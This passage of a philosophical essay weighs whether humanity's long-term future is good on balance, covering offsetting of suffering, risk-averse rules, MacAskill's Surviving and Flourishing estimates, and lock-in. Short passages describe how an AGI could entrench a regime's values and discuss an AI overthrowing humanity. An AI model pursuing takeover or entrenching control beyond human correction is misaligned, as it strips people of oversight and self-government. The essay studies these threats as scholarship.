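This future exceeds both of the survey's ratios. Giving suffering three or even a hundred times the weight makes the total smaller but still positive. The total is negative only if more than 999 good lives are needed to outweigh each bad one, if nothing can offset such suffering, or if good lives have no value. The simplest form of the procreation asymmetry implies a negative total because it gives good lives no value but counts bad lives against the total. On the version Mogensen discusses, this future may be neither better nor worse than one with no lives.

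Requiring 1,000 good lives to outweigh one extremely bad life is less extreme than it looks. The pilot asked about people who "generally suffer", and a lifetime of torture is much worse than that. If someone wants 100 happy people for each ordinary unhappy one, and thinks an extremely bad life is ten times as bad as an ordinary unhappy one, they will want 1,000 happy people for each extremely bad life.

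The size of a population can also determine whether it is good on the whole, even if the proportion of happy to miserable lives stays the same. Derek Parfit considered, and eventually rejected, the idea that each additional happy life adds less value than the one before, while each additional life of agony is as bad as the first. Suppose the total value of happy lives can never exceed that of the first 100 billion, and one life in a thousand is miserable. A population of a billion is still good on the whole, but a population of a quadrillion is very bad, because its trillion miserable lives far outweigh the limited value of its happy ones.

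All of these sums assume that happiness and suffering come in amounts one can add across people. Knutsson (2016) doubts that they do. Adding them requires a common scale with a true zero, as there is for length or weight. Without one, we can't say that Ann's suffering is twice as great as the happiness of each of Ben, Chloe and Diana, so that the total is −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Most economists reject such a scale for wellbeing, though some philosophers are more hopeful. Knutsson thinks that people who say a future contains more happiness than suffering are partly judging how good the happiness is and how bad the suffering is.

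If he is right, two people could agree on every fact about the quadrillion lives and still disagree about whether happiness predominates. The ratio of 999 to 1 wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it measures only the number of lives, not how good or bad each one is. MacAskill could accept this and defend his weights as moral judgments, but he would then have to argue for them with more than evidence about how the future will probably go.

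### Arguments for and against offsetting

The main argument against offsetting is the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, for any world of very happy people with no suffering, there is a better world that contains any number of lives of pure misery, provided it also contains enough lives that are barely worth living. Vinding reports that MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to the view he favours. Anthony DiGiovanni, in his 2021 critique of Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz's optimistic essay, points out that giving suffering extra weight doesn't avoid this conclusion. If suffering counts ten times as much, the second world needs ten times as many barely good lives. He therefore thinks it is at least reasonable to hold that no amount of good can outweigh sufficiently intense suffering.

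MacAskill replies that if one life of suffering outweighs any number of happy lives, then apparently so does any chance of such a life, however small. We would then have to prevent a one in a trillion trillion trillion chance of a life of suffering rather than guarantee a trillion lives of bliss. Vinding answers that this mixes a question about value with a separate puzzle about tiny probabilities. Given a choice between preventing a lifetime of torture for certain and creating those blissful lives, he would prevent the torture. DiGiovanni adds that adding up value in the ordinary way also gives strange results when there is a tiny chance of something enormously good.

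Both answers have some force, but nearly everything we do carries some small chance of contributing to terrible suffering. If any such chance outweighed all happiness, happiness would have almost no influence on our decisions. A less strict version of this view could ignore very small probabilities, but its defenders would have to specify a threshold.

People's behaviour also counts in favour of offsetting. They drive, take dangerous jobs and have children despite some risk of agony, and they often do these things again after experiencing it. One person who replied to Vinding argued that views which forbid such trades appeal mainly when we discuss cases far from our own experience. Another answered that someone who has recovered from an injury no longer grasps how bad it was. Someone who returns to a dangerous sport after months in hospital may be making the right choice, or may have forgotten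 how bad the pain was. It is hard to see why we should trust only the judgment made in pain or only the one made afterwards.

Evolution gives a further reason to distrust our intuitions. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* describes the argument that evolution has made us exaggerate the importance of suffering, for the same reason that it may have made pain stronger than pleasure. DiGiovanni mentions a bias in the opposite direction, because a species whose members thought life was not worth its suffering would leave few descendants. Since evolution could have distorted our judgment either way, this argument gives little support to either side.

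Mogensen describes a view with the opposite priority, on which some human lives may be so good that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh them. Each life has two scores, one for higher goods such as understanding and creativity and one for ordinary pleasures and pains, and the second matters only when the first is tied. He suggests that chickens raised for meat might have slightly bad lives, though he notes that many people think their lives are wretched. This view could answer some worries about farming, but not Vinding's, because his trillion victims have extremely bad lives, which would presumably give them a negative first score.

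### Comparing survival with extinction

Even a negative total wouldn't show that extinction is better, because other beings would still exist without us. Mogensen asks us to compare worlds with the same past that differ in whether humanity survives beyond a certain date, and to count every being that matters morally. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected to negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, because it would favour painlessly killing everyone. Mogensen replies that it favours this only if all other beings capable of suffering die too. If only humans died out, wild animals would remain, and there might be more of them, since the numbers of land vertebrates have fallen by an average of 28 percent over forty years.

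DiGiovanni considers this one of the strongest reasons for someone focused on suffering to want humanity to survive, but he expects other effects to outweigh it. People may take wildlife to other planets or simulate it. Even a one in a million chance that they do so on the scale of a million Earths adds one Earth's worth of wild animals in expectation, roughly as many as extinction would leave behind. If humanity survives, most of Earth's own wild animals may remain too. These figures support the conclusion only narrowly, and both are guesses.

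MacAskill agrees that factory farming will probably end, but notes that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large new source of suffering would have been badly wrong. He thinks artificial minds may be the next such source, since they are even stranger to us than animals are. He also argues that many optimists should be less optimistic, given their own view of value. On that view, a really good future is hard to achieve because it requires freedom, knowledge, love and much else together, while a very bad one may require only pain.

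Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued that if humans die out, other beings may settle space and create a worse future than humans would. DiGiovanni replies that if the human future is bad, human survival is better only if the other beings' future would be sufficiently worse. If there is a 20 percent chance that other beings take our place, their future must be more than five times as bad as ours.

DiGiovanni wants longtermists to prioritize improving the future, especially by preventing astronomical amounts of suffering, over preventing extinction. He doesn't conclude that anyone should hasten extinction, because doing so would discredit efforts to reduce suffering, be uncooperative toward people with other values, and risk disasters that fall short of extinction. He grants that reducing extinction risk is probably good if one counts happiness and suffering roughly equally. His essay came out before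 MacAskill's book, so it is not a reply to the argument from motives, but Vinding thinks MacAskill should have answered the essay's main points.

### Aversion to risk

Someone can accept both offsetting and an optimistic forecast but still reject MacAskill's conclusion because they don't want to gamble on the future. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life. A happy future of ten billion people for a billion years is worth 10¹⁹, and an equally long miserable one is worth −10¹⁹. He assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to the happy future, 1 in 10 million to the miserable one, and 1 in 100 to extinction within a century. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to a mediocre future worth 10¹¹.

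The happy future adds 10¹⁴ to the expected value of survival and the miserable one subtracts 10¹², so survival is well worth having. Pettigrew replaces expected value with a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. The weight is *R*(the chance of doing at least that well) − *R*(the chance of doing better), where *R*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ. If *k* is 1, the rule is the same as expected value. If *k* is 1.5, which represents a fairly moderate aversion to risk, a 50 percent chance of getting 100 and otherwise nothing is worth the same as getting about 35 for certain.

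At *k* = 1.5, the happy future's weight falls to about 3 in 100 million and the miserable one's rises to about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future then counts roughly five times as much, although it is a hundred times less likely. Anything that prevents extinction makes both futures more likely, so following the rule means giving money to an imaginary charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity.

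With these numbers, the recommendation reverses when *k* is a little above 1.4. MacAskill's position may be more vulnerable to this reversal than that figure suggests, because Pettigrew assumes that the worst future is only as bad as the best is good. If it is ten times as bad, the recommendation reverses at a *k* of about 1.2. MacAskill also told Vinding that reasonable moral uncertainty should make us somewhat averse to risk. To avoid the reversal, he would have to think that the worst futures are much less than a hundredth as likely as the best, and he may well think so.

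Pettigrew also argues that even people who don't mind risk should follow such a rule when they choose for others. He imagines a climber who must decide, without asking the companions roped to her, whether the group should go on. He thinks she should turn back if several of them would rather do that than risk serious injury, even if most would go on. Likewise, future people will probably include many who dislike risk.

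He expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject either the theory of what is good or the consequentialist ethics, and he is undecided himself. One could also keep both and deny that a risk-averse rule should govern moral choices, since the total view doesn't require one. But the climber's case gives some support to that rule, so someone who rejects it needs a better reason than disliking its implications.

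The result holds across a wide range of extinction probabilities. It is less stable if donations also make the better futures more likely, given that humanity survives. At *k* = 1.5, a small improvement in those odds makes a charity that works for a happy future the better choice, but at *k* = 2 even a large improvement does not.

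## MacAskill's later estimates, and what AI and lock-in do to them

In 2022 MacAskill thought the future would be good on balance but would fall far short of what it could be. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, he and Fin Moorhouse report that he then put its expected value, given survival, at less than 1 percent of what it might be. He raised this to about 10 percent after encountering some of the essay's arguments, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 percent after studying them in more depth. The footnote to the first figure cites *What We Owe the Future* without a page number or a calculation, so the figure was probably a rough judgment.

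MacAskill (2025) defines the percentages in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay. Extinction has a value of 0, and the "best feasible future", at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A eutopia is now any future worth at least 0.9, and a mostly-great future is worth more than 0.5. A future worth 0.1 is as good as a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction.

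An estimate of 10 percent is therefore an expected value, not a 10 percent chance that things go well, and you can't infer much from it about how much suffering to expect. It could mean a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future and otherwise nothing of value. It could also mean a 20 percent chance of the best feasible future, a 1 percent chance of a future ten times as bad as the best is good, and otherwise nothing of value, since 0.2 − (0.01 × 10) is also 0.1.

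### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill and Philip Trammell split the value of the future into two factors. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids an early catastrophe, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if it does. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth about 0, the expected value is roughly Surviving × Flourishing. The table starts from 80 percent for Surviving and 10 percent for Flourishing, which are close to MacAskill's estimates.

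| Illustration | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| Survival becomes certain | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Flourishing rises to 30 percent | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Flourishing rises to 100 percent | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

MacAskill compares certain survival with the last row, where the gain is 36 times as large. Nobody expects to achieve that, but the rise to 30 percent gains eight times as much as certain survival, and a rise from 10 to 12.5 percent gains as much as certain survival does.

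MacAskill and Trammell assume that Flourishing is positive. If it were −10 percent, making survival certain would lower the expected value from −0.08 to −0.10, but raising Flourishing by 20 points would still increase it by 0.16. Unlike the case for preventing extinction, the case for improving the future therefore doesn't depend on Flourishing being positive.

They also argue that a world in which someone has just averted a catastrophe is probably worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. Average Flourishing is 10 percent. But if a catastrophe would have happened without our help, there is a 95 percent chance that we live in the badly run world, and expected Flourishing falls to 1.9 percent. In a footnote, they allow that expected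 Flourishing could be negative in such cases, because dangerous worlds may also have more threats and suffering. Averting a catastrophe could then be bad even if the future is good on average.

### How AGI could cause lock-in

*What We Owe the Future* already warned that AGI could lock in one set of values, because software can be copied exactly and so can last indefinitely. The book also describes rulers who tried to eliminate rival values without AGI. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But rulers die, they can't choose what the next generation will believe, and their institutions may stop doing what they wanted.

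AGI could remove all of these limits. Drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, MacAskill describes how this could work. A dominant government writes a constitution, trains an AGI to understand it and have the goal of enforcing it, and builds police and military robots that obey the AGI. The government stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident can destroy it. As later versions learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals and interpret the constitution the same way.

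Rulers might also live indefinitely, or make copies of themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his mind. If rulers could also design their citizens, they would need little surveillance, because the citizens would sincerely support them. They wouldn't need all this technology at the start. A government that can secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty years to secure the next forty.

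The argument from motives relies on what most people want, which is good evidence about the future if many people keep shaping it and can correct one another's mistakes. If a few people lock in its course, their motives at that moment matter far more. MacAskill shares Althaus and Baumann's worry that sadists and psychopaths are more likely than other people to become dictators, and lock-in could make the damage they do permanent. A ruler who wanted only comfort and admiration would be much less dangerous, but could still waste nearly all of the future's potential value.

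Lock-in could also preserve good values. MacAskill suggests that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal principles into AGI-enforced institutions, the American founders will have shaped the very long-term future in a direction they would have liked.

He expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. In 2025 he cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77 percent chance of AGI by 2045. The book came out a few months before ChatGPT, and its dates for AGI are now mainly of historical interest. As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the leading laboratories' code and do a growing share of their research.

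### Why a very good future may be a narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most pleasant futures are not nearly as good as the best one. If they were, Flourishing would already be high. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and very little animal suffering. Its inhabitants might still be making a terrible mistake without noticing. They might own digital minds, or give them the vote and soon lose control of society to them. They might create blissful beings who understand nothing, when understanding matters, or live rich and accomplished lives when only bliss matters.

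To show how much one mistake can cost, they treat the future's value as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. A future with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average score of 0.78 but a value of only 0.02. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, is worth about 0.64, so the average future achieves about 5 percent of it. (The essay gives 0.48 for the best, because it uses the 99.9th percentile here.)

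That is close to MacAskill's current estimate, but only because the model has five factors. With ten, the average future achieves less than 1 percent of the value of the best possible future, which matches his 2022 estimate. Nobody knows how many factors there are, or how far they vary independently. The model also leaves out bad futures, since multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative result. It supports the claim that we will probably fall far short of the best, but it is no evidence that the future will be better than extinction.

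Whether value has an upper limit also affects how narrow the target is. On an unbounded view such as the total view, twice as many equally happy people are twice as good. We could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible. A civilisation that reached all those galaxies would still have to use their resources well, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the best uses to be far better than nearly all others.

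On a bounded view, additional good things matter less and less as value approaches a ceiling, and common-sense utopia might already be more than halfway to that ceiling. But if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity's share is so small that the ceiling has almost no effect on it, and the view is about as demanding as an unbounded one.

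If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose the view limits the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things separately, then adds the two. If one star system of good things is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, one star system of bad things is enough to get halfway to an equally deep floor. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would then lose about half of all achievable value by devoting one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things.

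A view could instead subtract the bad from the good and then apply the ceiling to what is left. A mostly-great future is then fairly easy to reach, even if it contains a lot of suffering. Another reason MacAskill and Moorhouse find this view hard to accept is that, if a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, adding a single utopian solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

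### Whether people will aim at it

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but planes are common because engineers try to build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore ask, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, whether people after AGI will work out what is best and care enough to do it. Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and bad reasoning, and would probably be better at ethics than any human. But people may not want that kind of advice. Politicians choose advisers who will help carry out their programme over ones who will tell them it is misguided. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after countless years of reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead.

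Reflection also might not lead everyone to the same values. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people prefer not to learn them, or learn them and don't care. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two people who agree that only happiness matters might still disagree about which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had.

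Great wealth might make people more generous, since they would run out of things to buy for themselves. Billionaires' giving is weak evidence against this. They hold about $16 trillion and give away roughly $50 billion a year, which is about 6 percent of what they would earn at a 5 percent return. Some selfish wants, such as the wish to own more galaxies, also have no natural limit.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. A rich collector can acquire most of the surviving coins that show Julius Caesar, because their owners would rather have the money. Similarly, most people might be satisfied with a wonderful Milky Way and let a small group of total utilitarians use the other galaxies, so that each group gets nearly everything it wants. People who care about digital minds could also pay indifferent owners to treat those minds well. This partly answers the worry that self-interested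 people will create helpless beings and mistreat them, if those who care have enough to offer.

Trade helps less when two groups want the same resources for different purposes. If both want to fill every galaxy with their own favourite experience, they can do little better than divide the galaxies between them. Trade may also fail because a few people hold all the power and none of them has the right values, or because a majority bans what a minority values most. Competition, rather than anyone's decisions, might shape the future, or people might adopt false beliefs that discourage any further thinking.

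### Threats

Bargaining also lets parties make threats. In Anthis's example, one party threatens to torture simulated copies of a rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse say in Forethought's essay that they haven't looked into the problem closely, and that researchers publish little about it because learning about threats can make them more likely.

Suppose that 1 percent of resources go to carrying out the worst threats and the other 99 percent to the best things. If good and bad count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bad things count a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. In a footnote, MacAskill gives his own weight for bad things as about 4 to 10, from unpublished work on moral uncertainty. With that weight, the future is worth between 0.89 and 0.95, still well above zero.

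But he doesn't expect people to put nearly all resources to their best use. If the other 99 percent achieve only a tenth of what they could, they contribute 0.099, while the threats, at a weight of 10, subtract 0.1, so the total is slightly below zero. If the future falls as far short of the best as MacAskill thinks, then much less deliberate harm is enough to make it bad on balance.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens on different moral views if people spend a small but meaningful share of resources on carrying out threats.

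| Moral view | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, bad subtracted from good first, bad not weighted heavily | Mostly-great future |
| The same, but bad weighted heavily | Not mostly great |
| Separate limits on good and bad, with the floor at least as deep as the ceiling is high | Zero at best |
| Ceiling on good, no floor on bad | Worse than extinction |
| No ceiling, bad not weighted heavily | Uncertain, and probably not mostly great |
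| No ceiling, bad weighted heavily | Not mostly great |

If people could prevent such threats, trade would lead to a mostly-great future on all of these views except those that set no upper limit on value. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that we should try hard to prevent them, even if this requires considerable sacrifices.

MacAskill nevertheless suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than reducing the risk of astronomical suffering, though he is far from certain. One reason is that he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. This is essentially the argument from motives, and threats are one of the cases it covers least well. His other reason is that these risks are hard to reduce, which has led many people who work on them to call themselves "clueless".

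### Whether anyone can improve the long-term future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) contains a counterexample. Suppose a world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioweapons from 1 percent to zero, but would lock in more authoritarian rule and make the future 5 percent less valuable. If survival without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it, but following Bostrom's rule would still mean choosing the government.

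Bostrom's rule would work if nearly all futures were either excellent or close to worthless. Bostrom suggests that sufficiently good civilisations might all move towards the best possible course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator could make society almost anything between the best and the worst. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it so that he wouldn't have to change.

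Another defence of Bostrom's rule is that all effects except extinction fade over time. MacAskill replies that lock-in would make some of them last, and that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation. Even if none did, there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of space. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and might be worth about 75 percent less than it seems. Likewise, an AI that overthrew humanity would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who wants to prevent this must believe they can tell which of the two civilisations would be better.

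That is a good reply to people who worry about AI takeover but refuse to judge anything else about the long-term future. It doesn't show that we can usually tell which lasting changes are good. Immortality could keep a tyrant in power forever, or give people time to learn from their mistakes. MacAskill's case is much stronger for preventing a global dictatorship than for, say, choosing a particular way to divide the stars.

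He sees tractability, or how much progress extra work would bring, as the biggest weakness in his case. Most people want to avoid dying in a pandemic, but few care how later generations divide up distant galaxies. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment, whereas rights for digital minds would need laws and perhaps treaties. Superintelligent systems might also do the research better later.

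MacAskill and Trammell reply that preventing AI takeover seemed just as hopeless a decade or so ago, when hardly any organisations worked on it. They admit they were sceptical themselves. Researchers made progress by starting with smaller versions of the problem, and people could do the same here, for example by working on the rules for asteroid mining before anyone claims other stars. The comparison shows that a neglected subject can become a productive field, but it doesn't show that the researchers will succeed in time.

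By their rough figures, the problem of poor futures is about 100 times as large as the risk of catastrophe and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but 10 to 100 times less tractable. Taken literally, the figures would make work on Flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on Surviving. They claim only that it is at least in the same range of priority, so they evidently don't put much trust in the figures. In August 2025, they also wrote that work in the most neglected areas looks better if AGI is at least three years away.
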